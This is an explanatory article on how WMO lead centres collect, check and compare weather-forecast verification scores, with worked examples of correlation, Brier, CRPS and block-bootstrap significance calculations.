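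In its 2015 guide, ECMWF gives a correlation of 0.5 as the point where the forecast is no better than climatology, and 0.6 as an empirical limit for skill in the largest weather patterns. The older models' systematic errors may explain the gap. Bengtsson wrote that all the models he knew had such errors, and they can raise the RMSE to the climatological level while the correlation is still above 0.5.

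The 0.6 threshold is therefore a convention with some evidence behind it, and forecast quality does not change abruptly there. In its current user guide, ECMWF treats it as the point after which the forecast positions of large highs and lows are no longer useful. The score of its main single forecast typically falls to 0.6 on about day eight or nine, and that of its ensemble average on about day ten. Individual forecasts differ a lot from these typical values. In seven ECMWF test forecasts from February 1976, the useful range varied from less than five days to more than eight.

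### Pressure gradients

Strong winds occur where the pressure changes a lot over a short distance, so a forecaster may care more about the pressure gradient than about the pressure itself. Centres measure errors in the gradient with the S1 score, which WMO requires only for sea-level pressure.

S1 = 100 × Σw e / Σw G

At each point, e is the sum of the sizes of the errors in the east-west and north-south gradients. To get G, the centre takes the steeper of the forecast and analysed gradients in each direction and adds the two results. It estimates all the gradients from differences between neighbouring grid points.

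Suppose the forecast pressure rises by 8 hPa from one point to its eastern neighbour, while the analysed pressure rises by 6 hPa. From south to north, both rise by 4 hPa. The error e is 2 + 0 = 2, and G is 8 + 4 = 12, so S1 at this point is 100 × 2/12, or about 17. A perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible score is 200, which occurs when the forecast gradients are as steep as the analysed ones but in the opposite direction.

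Because S1 depends only on gradients, a forecast that is 5 hPa too high everywhere can still get a perfect score. The score also depends on grid spacing, so the common grid matters here too. One reason to keep S1 is its long history, which lets meteorologists track how forecasts have improved over many years.

### Counting hits and misses

Average errors are less suitable for rain. Most places are dry on most days, and a forecast of a downpour is often more useful as a warning than as an exact amount. This is why centres send counts for rain, arranged in a contingency table. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives an invented example for a year of daily rain forecasts:

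| | Rain observed | No rain observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Users can calculate several scores from these counts:

- **Proportion correct:** (82 + 222) / 365 = 0.83. This looks good, but someone who forecast "no rain" every day would be right 71 per cent of the time.
- **Hit rate:** 82 / 105 = 0.78, the share of rainy days that the forecasts caught. A forecaster can raise it by predicting rain more often.
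- **False alarm ratio:** 38 / 120 = 0.32, the share of rain forecasts that were wrong.
- **Frequency bias:** 120 / 105 = 1.14. The forecasts predicted rain 14 per cent more often than it fell.
- **Threat score:** 82 / (82 + 38 + 23) = 0.57. This leaves out the 222 dry days that the forecasts got right, which would otherwise dominate the result for a rare event.

Some hits happen by chance. Picking 120 days at random would catch about 120 × 105 / 365 = 34.5 of the rainy ones. The equitable threat score subtracts these chance hits from both parts of the fraction, giving (82 − 34.5) / (143 − 34.5), or 0.44. This makes comparisons between wet and dry regions fairer, because chance hits are more common where it often rains.

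The Manual requires contingency tables for wind speed as well as rain. The thresholds are 5, 10 and 15 metres per second for wind speed, and 2 and 7 oktas (eighths of the sky) for cloud cover.

ECMWF also directs centres to a rainfall score called SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space). SEEPS uses each station's climatology to divide days into dry, light-rain and heavy-rain categories, whereas the Manual uses fixed thresholds. The penalty for forecasting the wrong category depends on how common the categories are at that station. A perfect forecast scores 0, and unskilled forecasts average 1.

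According to WMO, its coordination group agreed to a one-year trial in which SEEPS would be calculated for the global centres' rainfall forecasts and the results posted on a password-protected part of the lead centre's website. The Manual still specifies contingency tables and does not list SEEPS among the scores.

### Averaging over a month

A centre calculates scores for each day's forecasts and then has to combine them into a monthly figure. It takes an ordinary average for the mean error and the mean absolute error, but RMSEs and correlations need an extra step.

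If the RMSE is 20 metres on one day and 40 metres on another, the centre averages their squares, 400 and 1,600, to get 1,000, and takes the square root. The result is 31.6 metres, whereas averaging the two RMSEs directly would give 30. Treating both days as one large set of grid points would also give 31.6 metres, so the result does not depend on how the centre divides up the data.

For correlations, WMO requires the Fisher transform, or Z-transform:

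z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The transform converts a correlation of 0.9 to 1.472 and a correlation of 0.5 to 0.549. Their average is 1.011, which converts back to a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary average. The transform stretches the scale near 1, where small differences matter more. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the remaining distance to a perfect correlation, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 barely reduces it.

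These methods give different weight to bad days. Suppose nine forecasts have an RMSE of 20 metres and a correlation of 0.9, and a tenth fails badly, with an RMSE of 60 metres and a correlation of 0.1. The combined RMSE is 26.8 metres, worse than the ordinary average of 24, but the combined correlation is 0.87, better than the ordinary average of 0.82. A reader who looks only at monthly correlations could therefore overlook an occasional serious failure.

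Contingency tables are easier to combine because users can add the counts. If the forecasts correctly predicted the only heavy rainfall in one month and 10 out of 20 in the next, the hit rate for the two months is 11 / 21, or 52 per cent. Averaging the monthly rates of 100 and 50 per cent would give 75 per cent.

A monthly average includes all forecasts for days in that month, regardless of when they started. A ten-day forecast from 25 January therefore counts towards February. WMO also specifies annual averages of errors in 500 hPa height outside the tropics and in wind at one or two levels, for lead times of 24, 72 and 120 hours. The lead centre can add confidence intervals if it receives daily scores.

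### Scoring an ensemble

The scores for an ensemble also have to measure how well it represents uncertainty. Centres must send the ensemble spread, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and scores for the ensemble mean to the lead centre in Tokyo.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) specifies which ensemble to score when verifying an ensemble prediction system (EPS). A centre that advises its users to combine the members of two successive runs must score the combined ensemble. But it must score the raw forecasts, before any statistical correction, so the scores may understate the quality of the forecasts that people receive.

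The ensemble mean is the average of all the members. Centres score it like a single forecast, with an RMSE and an anomaly correlation. The spread measures how far the members are from their mean:

Spread = √[average over all points of (1/M) Σ(member − ensemble mean)²]

M is the number of members, and Σ is the sum over them. If three members forecast temperatures of 4, 6 and 11 °C at one point, their mean is 7 °C. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 1 and 16, and their average is 8.67. The spread is the square root of that average, 2.9 °C.

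Over many forecasts, the spread should be about as large as the RMSE of the ensemble mean. A smaller spread means that the ensemble is overconfident. The sample file in the guideline covers Japanese forecasts of sea-level pressure over the northern hemisphere in October 2003. After one day, the RMSE was 1.7 hPa and the spread was 2.1 hPa, so the members differed more than they should have. After nine days, the two nearly matched, at 7.4 and 7.3 hPa.

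The CRPS takes account of the whole range of members:

CRPS = ∫[P(x) − O(x)]² dx

P(x) is the proportion of members with a value of x or less. O(x) is 0 below the observed value and 1 from the observed value upwards. If the observed temperature is 8 °C in the three-member example, the calculation has three parts:

| Temperature range | P | O | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 °C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 × 2 = 0.22 |
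| 6 to 8 °C | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 × 2 = 0.89 |
| 8 to 11 °C | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 × 3 = 0.33 |

The CRPS is 1.44 °C, and lower is better. An ensemble gets a low score if its members are close together and near the observed value.

For a single forecast, the CRPS is the same as the absolute error. If the forecast is 11 °C and the observed value is 8 °C, P and O differ by 1 between 8 and 11 °C and agree everywhere else, so the CRPS is 3 °C. The CRPS of an ensemble can therefore be compared directly with the absolute error of a single forecast.

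The guideline's sample figures for 500 hPa height in January 2009 compare the Japanese ensemble with its control forecast, the member that starts from the centre's unaltered analysis. In the northern hemisphere, the ensemble's CRPS after one day was 5.3 metres, against 7.1 metres for the control forecast, an advantage of 25 per cent. After nine days, the figures were 44.6 and 63.2 metres, an advantage of 29 per cent.

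A small ensemble tends to have a worse CRPS than a large one from the same model, because fewer members give a rougher estimate of the probabilities. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* describes a "fair" version of the score that corrects for the number of members. The formula in the Japanese guideline has no such correction, so part of the difference between two centres' scores may come from the sizes of their ensembles.

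### Scoring probabilities

Many users want the probability of a particular event, such as more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day. The basic score for these forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ(p − o)²

In the Brier score, N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is a proper score, and a perfect score is 0.

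WMO recommends that centres send a reliability table, which groups the forecasts by their probability and records how often the event followed. Suppose an ensemble produced 1,000 forecasts for more than 5 millimetres of rain:

| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 50% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 90% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 490 | 49% |

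In the 10 per cent group, the 60 events each have a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81, and the 340 other cases each have 0.1², or 0.01. These errors add up to 52. The 50 per cent group adds 200 × 0.25, or 50, and the 90 per cent group adds another 52. The total is 154, so the Brier score is 154 / 1,000, or 0.154.

This number means little unless one knows how hard the event was to predict. For an event that happens 2 per cent of the time, a constant forecast of 2 per cent gets a Brier score of about 0.02 without any knowledge of the day's weather. The Brier skill score therefore compares the forecasts with a constant forecast of the event's average frequency. In the rain example, a constant forecast of 49 per cent would score 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499. The skill score is 1 − 0.154 / 0.2499, or 0.38, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant forecast.

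The table also shows where the remaining error comes from. In 1973 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. All three groups are off by 5 percentage points, so this term is 0.05², or 0.0025. A lower value is better, despite the term's name.

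Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days with a high chance of rain from days with a low chance. For each group, the calculation squares the difference between its observed frequency and the overall 49 per cent, and weights the result by the group's share of the forecasts:

0.4 × (0.15 − 0.49)² + 0.2 × (0.45 − 0.49)² + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.49)² = 0.098

Uncertainty is 0.2499, the score of the constant forecast, and depends only on the weather. The three parts give 0.0025 − 0.0984 + 0.2499 = 0.154, as before. If the centre corrected its probabilities to 15, 45 and 85 per cent, the Brier score would fall only to 0.1515. To improve much further, the centre would need forecasts that better distinguish wet days from dry days.

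Real reliability tables have more rows. The Japanese guideline includes one for a 25-member ensemble, with a row for each number of members that predicted the event, from 0 to 25. The event is sea-level pressure more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal, one day ahead, in October 2003. When all 25 members predicted it, it happened in 97 per cent of cases. When 13 did, it happened in only 30 per cent, so the raw probabilities in the middle of the range were much too high. The counts in the file are not whole numbers because each grid point is weighted by the cosine of its latitude.

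Centres send the tables so that the lead centre can calculate several scores from the same data. A WMO team recommended this approach at a meeting in Tokyo (WMO, 2001). Besides the Brier skill score, the lead centre produces the relative operating characteristic (ROC), a curve showing the trade-off between catching events and raising false alarms. Someone who acts on the rain forecasts only when they give a 90 per cent chance catches 69 per cent of the events and acts needlessly on 12 per cent of the other days. Acting at 50 per cent or more raises these figures to 88 and 33 per cent.

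The area under this curve is 0.84, where 0.5 means no skill and 1 is perfect. The area depends only on how the forecasts rank the days. If the centre had stated probabilities of 30, 40 and 50 per cent for the same groups, the area would be the same, even though the probabilities would be badly wrong. Readers therefore also need the reliability figures.

The lead centre also uses the tables to estimate the forecasts' economic value. Suppose a builder can pay 50 euros to cover a site for the day, and loses 100 euros if it rains on the uncovered site. Covering it only when the forecast is 90 per cent costs 20,000 euros over the 1,000 days, and rain on 150 of the other days costs another 15,000, for a total of 35,000. Without forecasts, the cheapest choice is never to cover the site, which costs 49,000. With perfect forecasts, the cost would be 24,500. The forecasts therefore provide 57 per cent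 of the possible saving.

If covering the site costs only 20 euros, the builder should cover it whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or higher. The total cost is then 18,000 euros, compared with 20,000 for covering the site every day and 9,800 with perfect forecasts. The same forecasts now provide only 20 per cent of the possible saving, because cheap protection is worth buying almost regardless of the forecast.

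## Submitting, checking and publishing the scores

A centre that makes ten-day forecasts from both midnight and noon has to compute about 9,200 mandatory upper-air scores a day. These cover 460 combinations of area, variable, level, score and reference, each at ten lead times and for two starting times. Over a 30-day month that is about 276,000 values, and each must be correctly labelled to be usable.

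WMO requires centres to send the scores for all forecasts verified in a month as soon as possible after the month ends, but it sets no deadline.

### From emailed averages to daily scores

Centres used to email each other only monthly average scores. In January 2011, WMO's coordination group agreed that centres would instead send a score for each day, still in monthly batches, and that the lead centre would do the averaging. This removed one calculation that centres could do differently. Daily scores also show whether a bad monthly average came from one failed forecast or from mediocre forecasts throughout the month.

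A password-protected file server at ECMWF was to replace the emails. Each centre could upload its own scores there and download everyone else's. The group chose comma-separated text files because programs can read them easily and centres could produce them with little technical work. The Canadian centre, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), the Met Office and ECMWF were to start sending the new files by June 2011, and the old and new formats would run in parallel until at least December.

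The change took longer than that. When WMO reviewed progress in May 2012, JMA planned to start in July, the Canadian centre in the autumn and the Met Office in November. The change may still be incomplete, because the current Manual calls for averages and mentions daily scores only as something the lead centre can use if it receives them.

### One month's surface scores

Surface scores go in separate files, in a format similar to that of the upper-air files. ECMWF asks for one file per variable and month. The file name contains the date, a four-letter code for the centre and an abbreviation for the variable. For example, 201602_ecmf_rh2m.svs.gz holds ECMWF's scores for relative humidity two metres above the ground in February 2016. The ending "gz" indicates the compression format.

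Each line of a file contains one score or one contingency table for one station. The table below decodes the first line of a sample from ECMWF, for a station on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi.

| Information | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| Centre and model | ecmf, hr_0001 |
| Month | February 2016 |
| Time and lead time | 00 Universal Time, 0 hours |
| Station | 97146, at 4.1° S, 122.43° E |
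| Model grid point | 4.147° S, 122.484° E |
| Height of the station | 50 metres |
| Height of the model's ground | 163 metres |
| Variable and score | Cloud cover, contingency table |
| Thresholds | 2 and 6 oktas |
| Counts | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 21 |

A user can work out from this that the grid point is about eight kilometres from the station and that the model's ground is 113 metres too high. The counts cover 28 days. The model had less than 2 oktas of cloud on all 28, while the station reported at least 6 oktas on 21 of them.

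The lines that follow give only what has changed from the line above. The second line, for example, contains only a new lead time, three hours, and new counts. This keeps the files small, but if a program drops or reorders a line, the lines after it can end up with the wrong label. When a centre has no value for a score, it leaves out the whole line so that nobody can mistake a missing value for a zero.

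The centre uploads the file to an "incoming" folder on ECMWF's server. ECMWF's system scans the folder periodically and checks the syntax of new files. If a file passes, the system moves it to an archive and loads its contents into the lead centre's database.

### What a syntax check can miss

A correctly written file can still contain wrong numbers, as ECMWF's own sample does. It gives a mean error of −60.92 for cloud cover, although the instructions give the unit as oktas, which range from 0 to 8. The figure is presumably a percentage. The sample also uses thresholds of 2 and 6 oktas, whereas the Manual specifies 2 and 7.

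The instructions define the time label in one place as the time for which the forecast is valid, and in another as the time at which it started. A 36-hour forecast that starts at midnight is valid at noon, so one centre could label it midnight and another could label it noon.

ECMWF warns centres about the order of the counts in a contingency table. With a single threshold, the file lists false alarms first, then correct forecasts of no event, then hits, then misses. The invented year of rain forecasts in the previous section should appear as 38/222/82/23. If a centre wrote the counts in the more usual order, 82/38/23/222, they would still add up to 365 days, but the calculated hit rate would be 9 per cent instead of 78.

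WMO therefore also requires the lead centre to look for missing or suspect data and to consult the centre concerned. The Manual does not define "suspect", but simple arithmetic can reveal some mistakes. An RMSE can never be smaller than the size of the mean error. If a centre has also sent the recommended RMS sizes of its forecast and analysed anomalies, F and A, the lead centre can compare the RMSE with the anomaly correlation, r. When the average anomalies over the area are small:

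RMSE² ≈ F² + A² − 2rFA

In the four-point example from the previous section, F was 54.5 metres, A was 50.0 metres and r was 0.89. The formula gives an RMSE of about 25 metres, close to the true value of 24.4. If the centre had reported 35 metres, at least one of its numbers would be wrong. But this kind of test could not detect that a centre had used last year's station list, because its scores would still be consistent with one another.

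### From the database to the chart

The lead centre's test website went online in January 2012. Users could choose an area, a variable and a score, show or hide individual centres, zoom in, and click on a curve to read its values. They could also save their own versions of the charts.

The ensemble exchange has a simpler procedure, which the Japan Meteorological Agency describes in its guideline. A centre registers its internet address, receives a login and uploads text files each month. One file contains the scores for the ensemble mean and the spread, another the CRPS, and a third the reliability tables. The files are available on the agency's website within a day.

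To correct a mistake, the centre overwrites the file under the same name. Under the guideline, it does not have to note what changed, so someone who downloaded the first version may never learn that it was wrong.

A centre can also submit scores for another centre's ensemble, with both centres' names in the file name. This would allow an independent check, since two sets of scores for the same forecasts should agree.

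### What centres and lead centres have to provide

Each centre must also confirm in its yearly report to the deterministic lead centre that it has switched to the new list of radiosonde stations. The Manual requires the lead centre to collect this information every year.

The duties of the lead centres differ somewhat between types of forecast:

| Type of forecast | What centres deposit | Yearly information the lead centre must collect | Reference data it must supply |
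|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Scores and counts | Implementation of the rules and model changes | Climatology and lists of observations |
| Ensemble | Scores and reliability tables | None listed | Climatology and lists of observation sites |
| Ocean waves | Forecasts | Changes to forecast systems | Observations and lists of them |
| Tropical cyclones | Forecasts | None listed | Observations, including the tracks that storms actually took |

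The missing entry for ensembles is odd, because a new model or scoring program can change their scores too. Users have to find out about such changes some other way, and one place to look is the centre's own website. The Met Office's *World Meteorological Centre Exeter*, for instance, links to verification statistics and to the descriptions of its forecasting systems that the Manual requires.

All the lead centres must keep an archive that lets users follow trends, publish up-to-date charts and documentation, and give contact details so that national weather services can comment on whether the information is useful. ECMWF names Thomas Haiden as the contact for comments on the deterministic exchange.

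WMO recommends, but does not require, that lead centres also supply software for calculating the scores. ECMWF's list of guidance for participants covers the formulas, file formats, climatology and station lists, but includes no scoring program. A shared program would remove many of the remaining differences between centres, although each centre would still have to give it the right forecasts and observations.

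### Sending scores, counts or forecasts

How much users have to trust a centre depends on what it sends. For upper-air forecasts, each centre sends finished scores, so users have to trust that it picked the right observations, put the forecast on the grid correctly, applied the right formula and included every day. The lead centre needs few resources for this, because the files are small and the centres do the calculations.

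When centres exchange finished scores, each maintains its own scoring program, and a mistake in one program looks like a difference in forecast quality. Changes to the scoring rules are also slow. The rules that WMO's Congress approved in 2011 required each centre to rewrite part of its program, and old scores don't change unless the centre rescores its old forecasts.

For rain, wind speed, cloud cover and ensemble probabilities, centres send counts or reliability tables. Users can calculate the final scores from these themselves, though they still have to trust how the centre matched forecasts with what happened. If researchers later develop a better score for rain, anyone can apply it to the existing counts.

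The choice of thresholds and areas limits this flexibility. Counts for 10 and 50 millimetres of rain cannot show how well a model predicts 20 millimetres. Surface counts are separate for each station, but the ensemble tables combine results from a whole hemisphere or the entire tropics, so a weather service in Chile cannot extract the results for Chile.

An earlier system for seasonal forecasts, described in WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, dealt with this problem by asking for results at three levels of detail. The first level was scores for large regions, and the second was scores for each point on a 2.5° grid. At the third level, centres supplied a contingency table for every grid point, so a national service could add up the tables for its own territory and calculate whatever score it needed.

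This was a lot of work for the centres, so WMO let them introduce it in stages. They could provide the first two levels in the first year, the third by the middle of the second year, and estimates of statistical significance by the end of that year.

Wave forecasting centres provide the forecasts themselves, as grids of values for wind and for the height, period and direction of the waves. ECMWF fetches the files from a server at each centre. It then compares the forecasts with measurements from about 400 buoys and platforms, most of them near coasts. ECMWF updates the data monthly and the scores every three months.

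Haiden and colleagues give two reasons for this choice: it is easier to sustain in the long term, and it leaves ECMWF free to add new scores and new observations, such as those from drifting buoys. If centres exchanged finished scores, each would have to obtain the buoy data and change its program. With the forecasts in its archive, ECMWF can do this once for everyone and can also apply new scores to past forecasts.

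This flexibility creates extra work for the lead centre. In 2019, ECMWF was receiving forecasts from 14 centres and had to resolve 10 to 15 data problems a month on average. Most involved incomplete or corrupted files, often after a technical change at the centre that sent them. Haiden and colleagues warned that the number had to fall for the lead centre to keep going in the longer term, which somewhat weakens the first of their two reasons.

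When centres send their forecasts to ECMWF, they all depend on ECMWF's scoring program instead of one another's, and ECMWF's own wave model is in the comparison. A mistake in that program would probably affect all the models in a similar way, so it would distort the ranking less than a mistake by one centre that scored itself. But it would be harder for outsiders to find. The Manual requires the wave lead centre to share the statistics it computes, but not the forecasts needed to check them.

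WMO has chosen the same approach for tropical cyclones.

Data volume is no longer a convincing reason to avoid this approach for upper-air forecasts. The mandatory variables fill 17 grids of 29,040 points each. With ten lead times and two runs a day, that makes about 10 million values, a thousand times the number of scores. But at four bytes per value, they take up only about 40 megabytes a day, plus a little more for the analyses. ECMWF already archives ensemble forecasts from 13 global centres for TIGGE, a WMO research project.

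The radiosonde scores would be harder, because they use each model's own, much finer grid. Centres would have to send either the full grid or the forecast values at every station.

### Participation and compliance

The Manual prints its "shall" rules in bold and its recommendations in ordinary type. A WMO expert team on operational forecasting monitors compliance and reports to the committee in charge of the forecasting system and to the Commission for Observation, Infrastructure and Information Systems. If a centre's scores fail to arrive, the lead centre contacts that centre. The Manual's section on verification sets no penalty for a centre that still sends nothing. The main pressure to submit is probably that other centres and forecasters can see the gap in the charts.

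In the fourteen-centre table from May 2012, the rows for the Chinese national service, the United States Navy's centre and Brazil's CPTEC were blank. Germany's row showed only that it had access to the new climatology. WMO's secretariat was to send the report to all the centres and ask them to fill in the table, so a blank row may have meant either that a centre was doing nothing or that it hadn't answered.

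The number of centres reporting today is less certain, because the lead centres' instructions list names without confirming who has sent scores recently. ECMWF's instructions for surface scores name eleven centres, followed by dots to show that the list is incomplete. These are the fourteen from 2012 minus the three with blank rows, which suggests that those three joined late or never joined. JMA's guideline for ensembles, updated in March 2024, has names for thirteen centres, including the Chinese and Brazilian ones. Each exchange therefore probably receives scores from between eleven and fourteen centres.

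Access to the results has widened over time. In 2011 the coordination group planned to keep the deterministic charts behind a password during development and had not decided whether to open them to the public afterwards. In 2012 it recommended giving all WMO members access through their WMO accounts. ECMWF's public verification page now refers readers to the websites of the deterministic, ensemble and wave lead centres for comparisons with other models. Getting the original deterministic score files still requires access to ECMWF's file server, but JMA publishes the ensemble tables and charts on its website.

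## Judging whether one centre is better than another

The lead centre's charts show which centre had the smallest error last month, but that centre may not have a better model, because a small gap between two scores can be due to chance. WMO treats every verification score as an estimate of a "true" value that would take an infinite number of forecasts to know.

### Why small gaps can be chance

Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, measured how much forecast scores can differ by chance. Geer ran ECMWF's forecasting system twice over the same two and a half years, the second time with a technical change that caused tiny numerical differences but left the science the same. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these differences grew until the two runs produced different forecasts. Neither version was better, but over 60 forecasts their errors could differ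 by 1 per cent. Many real improvements to a model reduce errors by less than 0.5 per cent.

An earlier incident had made Geer suspicious of apparently significant results. After finding a bug in a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), researchers repeated a set of experiments with 360 forecasts each. The original experiments had shown a statistically significant effect on seven-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, but in the repeat the effect was in the southern hemisphere.

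Sixty days of forecasts also contain less information than 60 independent tests. A weather pattern that is hard to predict can last for a week or more, so bad days come in groups. In Geer's main run, the errors of five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere had a correlation of 0.6 from one day to the next. If the correlation is r after one day, r² after two days and so on, the number of independent cases is roughly:

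Independent cases = days × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.6, a 30-day month is worth only seven or eight independent days.

### Comparing forecasts for the same days

Most of the variation in daily scores comes from the weather, which is the same for every centre. In Geer's main run, five-day forecast errors reached 65 metres in winter and sometimes fell to 20 metres in summer. A user can remove much of this variation with a paired comparison, which involves subtracting one centre's error from the other's on each day and studying the differences.

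Suppose two centres have average errors of 45.0 and 45.7 metres over 90 days, and both centres' daily errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the days are independent, the 90 per cent intervals for the two averages are 43.3 to 46.7 metres and 44.0 to 47.4 metres. The intervals mostly overlap, so the centres look equally good.

If both centres tend to do badly on the same days, the daily differences vary much less than the errors. With a correlation of 0.955 between the two centres' errors, the differences have a standard deviation of only 3 metres. The 90 per cent interval for the average difference is then 0.7 ± 0.5 metres, compared with 0.7 ± 2.5 metres if the errors are not paired by day.

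Pairing also reduces the effect of persistent weather. When Geer compared two versions of ECMWF's system, the day-to-day correlation was 0.6 for the errors but only 0.07 for the differences in error between the versions. The correlation would probably be higher for differences between two centres with different models, because one model may handle a particular weather pattern better for as long as it lasts.

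A paired comparison requires scores for the same dates and starting times. Thépaut (2015), in *Verification scores including polar verification*, noted that some dates were missing from the Canadian centre's polar forecasts for 2009, which affected its scores for that year. If the missing days were hard to forecast, the centre's average would look better than it should. Leaving out those days for every centre would solve this, but that can't be done if the centres have sent only monthly averages.

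### The Manual's bootstrap

To calculate an interval, WMO suggests a block bootstrap, which estimates how much an average might have changed with a different selection of days. For 90 daily differences, it works like this:

1. Divide the differences into 30 blocks of three consecutive days.
2. Pick 30 blocks at random, returning each one before picking the next. Some blocks will appear more than once and others not at all.
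3. Calculate the average of the 90 values in the new sample.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the averages and find the values with 5 per cent of them below and 5 per cent above. These are the limits of the 90 per cent interval.

If the interval for the difference between two centres' scores excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Resampling whole blocks of days keeps neighbouring days together, so the new samples retain some of the persistence of real weather. The method does not assume that scores are normally distributed, and it works for correlations as well as errors.

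To compare two centres, the lead centre needs their daily scores, because a monthly average doesn't show how much the scores varied from day to day. The Manual doesn't mention pairing the two centres' scores by day, so a lead centre could follow the instructions and still publish a separate, much wider interval for each centre instead of one for the difference between them.

The method of averaging can also decide which centre comes first. Geer takes the ordinary average of the daily RMSEs, whereas WMO averages their squares and then takes the square root. Suppose one centre has RMSEs of 20 and 40 metres on two days, and another has RMSEs of 28 and 33 metres. The first has the lower ordinary average, at 30 metres against 30.5. The second is ahead under WMO's method, at 30.6 metres against 31.6. A bootstrap can use either method, but should match the published chart.

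The Manual gives this procedure only for upper-air scores. In May 2012, WMO's coordination group listed confidence intervals among the points still to be agreed for surface weather, and the current surface rules don't include any. Centres send one set of surface results per station each month, so a winter gives only three values per station. A user could resample the stations instead, but neighbouring stations have much the same weather, so they are not independent either.

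### A worked example

Suppose one centre's error averages 0.7 metres lower than another's over 90 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the days are independent, the standard error of the average is 3 / √90, or 0.32 metres. A 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from 0.18 to 1.22 metres. This interval excludes zero, so the first centre seems to be better.

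If the differences have a day-to-day correlation of 0.4, the number of independent cases falls to 90 × 0.6 / 1.4, or about 39, and the standard error rises to 0.48 metres. The interval then runs from −0.09 to 1.49 metres. Because it includes zero, these 90 days are not enough to show that the first centre is better. If the average and the variation stayed the same, it would take about 116 days to exclude zero.

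The Manual's three-day blocks would give a different answer:

| Treatment of the 90 days | Independent cases | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All days independent | 90 | 0.18 to 1.22 m |
| Three-day blocks | About 55 | 0.03 to 1.37 m |
| Full effect of a 0.4 correlation | About 39 | −0.09 to 1.49 m |

The interval from three-day blocks is approximate, since each bootstrap gives a slightly different result. It is also too narrow, because the method picks each block separately and so loses the correlation between the last day of one block and the first day of the next. Blocks of a week would produce an interval that includes zero. WMO bases the three-day length on the calculated correlation between forecasts on successive days. Three days is probably long enough for differences as weakly correlated as Geer's, but someone comparing two centres should check the correlation first.

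Small improvements take much longer to confirm. Geer removed one of seven similar satellite instruments from ECMWF's system, and the average five-day error rose by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5 per cent. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.76 metres. With 60 independent forecasts, the 95 per cent interval would be 0.18 ± 0.45 metres. Excluding zero would take about 370 forecasts, and more if they were correlated.

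Forecasting centres now test their own upgrades on samples of this size or larger. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows results from more than 400 ensemble forecasts and more than 1,000 single forecasts for the upgrade that ECMWF introduced in November 2024. *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues) applies significance tests to correlation scores, along with power analysis, which estimates the chance of detecting a real improvement.

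### Looking at many scores at once

The mandatory upper-air scores provide about 9,200 ways to compare two centres. If the centres were equally good, on average about 920 of the 90 per cent intervals for the difference in score would exclude zero. Someone looking through all the charts could easily find a region and lead time where either centre seemed ahead.

The number of independent comparisons is much smaller, because errors at 500 and 250 hPa tend to rise and fall together, as do errors on days five and six. Even so, 12 independent comparisons have a 72 per cent chance of producing at least one false result at the 90 per cent level, and a 46 per cent chance at the 95 per cent level. Geer estimated the risk at one in two for a study of three forecast experiments.

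One solution is to choose the score before looking at the results. Another is to widen the intervals. For 12 independent comparisons, intervals about 60 per cent wider would keep the overall risk of a false result at 10 per cent. In the worked example, the wider interval would include zero even if all 90 days were independent.

Geer also warns against treating good scores at consecutive lead times as separate pieces of evidence. The same few lucky forecasts can put a centre ahead on days four, five and six.

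### Differences that more data cannot remove

Using more forecasts makes it less likely that a difference in scores is due to chance, but it doesn't make an unequal comparison fair. The exchange measures lead time from a forecast's nominal start, not from when users receive it. A centre that waits longer for observations can make a better analysis, but its forecast then arrives later, and the scores don't reflect the delay. Geer treats a 1 per cent change in error as worth about one hour of lead time. At that rate, a forecast that arrives three hours later needs about 3 per cent less error to make up for the delay.

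The choice of reference data can also change the ranking. Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF did not lead in two-day forecasts of tropical wind at 850 hPa when each centre verified against its own analysis, but had the smallest overall error in tropical wind when centres verified against radiosondes. They explain that smooth analyses and forecasts can reduce the RMSE, but that this helps less when centres verify against observations.

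Users also have to check which rules a chart follows. EMC, the American national centre's modelling branch, has compared its model with those of ECMWF, the Met Office, the Canadian and Japanese centres and the United States Navy. It used a 2.5° grid and a climatology for 1959–1998, so its anomaly correlations cannot be compared directly with the lead centre's.

### How the centres rank now

Among models based on physical equations, ECMWF has the best medium-range forecasts of the upper air. Haiden and colleagues put its lead in the northern hemisphere at about a third of a day, so its seven-day forecast there is about as good as another centre's forecast for six days and 16 hours.

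Geer equates a day of lead time with a difference in error of about 20 per cent, so ECMWF's advantage of a third of a day corresponds to roughly 7 per cent. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because Geer found that chance produced a gap of only 1 per cent over 60 forecasts, and ECMWF leads in both hemispheres.

Germany's national weather service (DWD) often does better near the ground. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) found that DWD generally led in the exchanged surface scores for the winter of 2025–26, with ECMWF "in the middle ground". The table gives the most recent results for different types of forecast.

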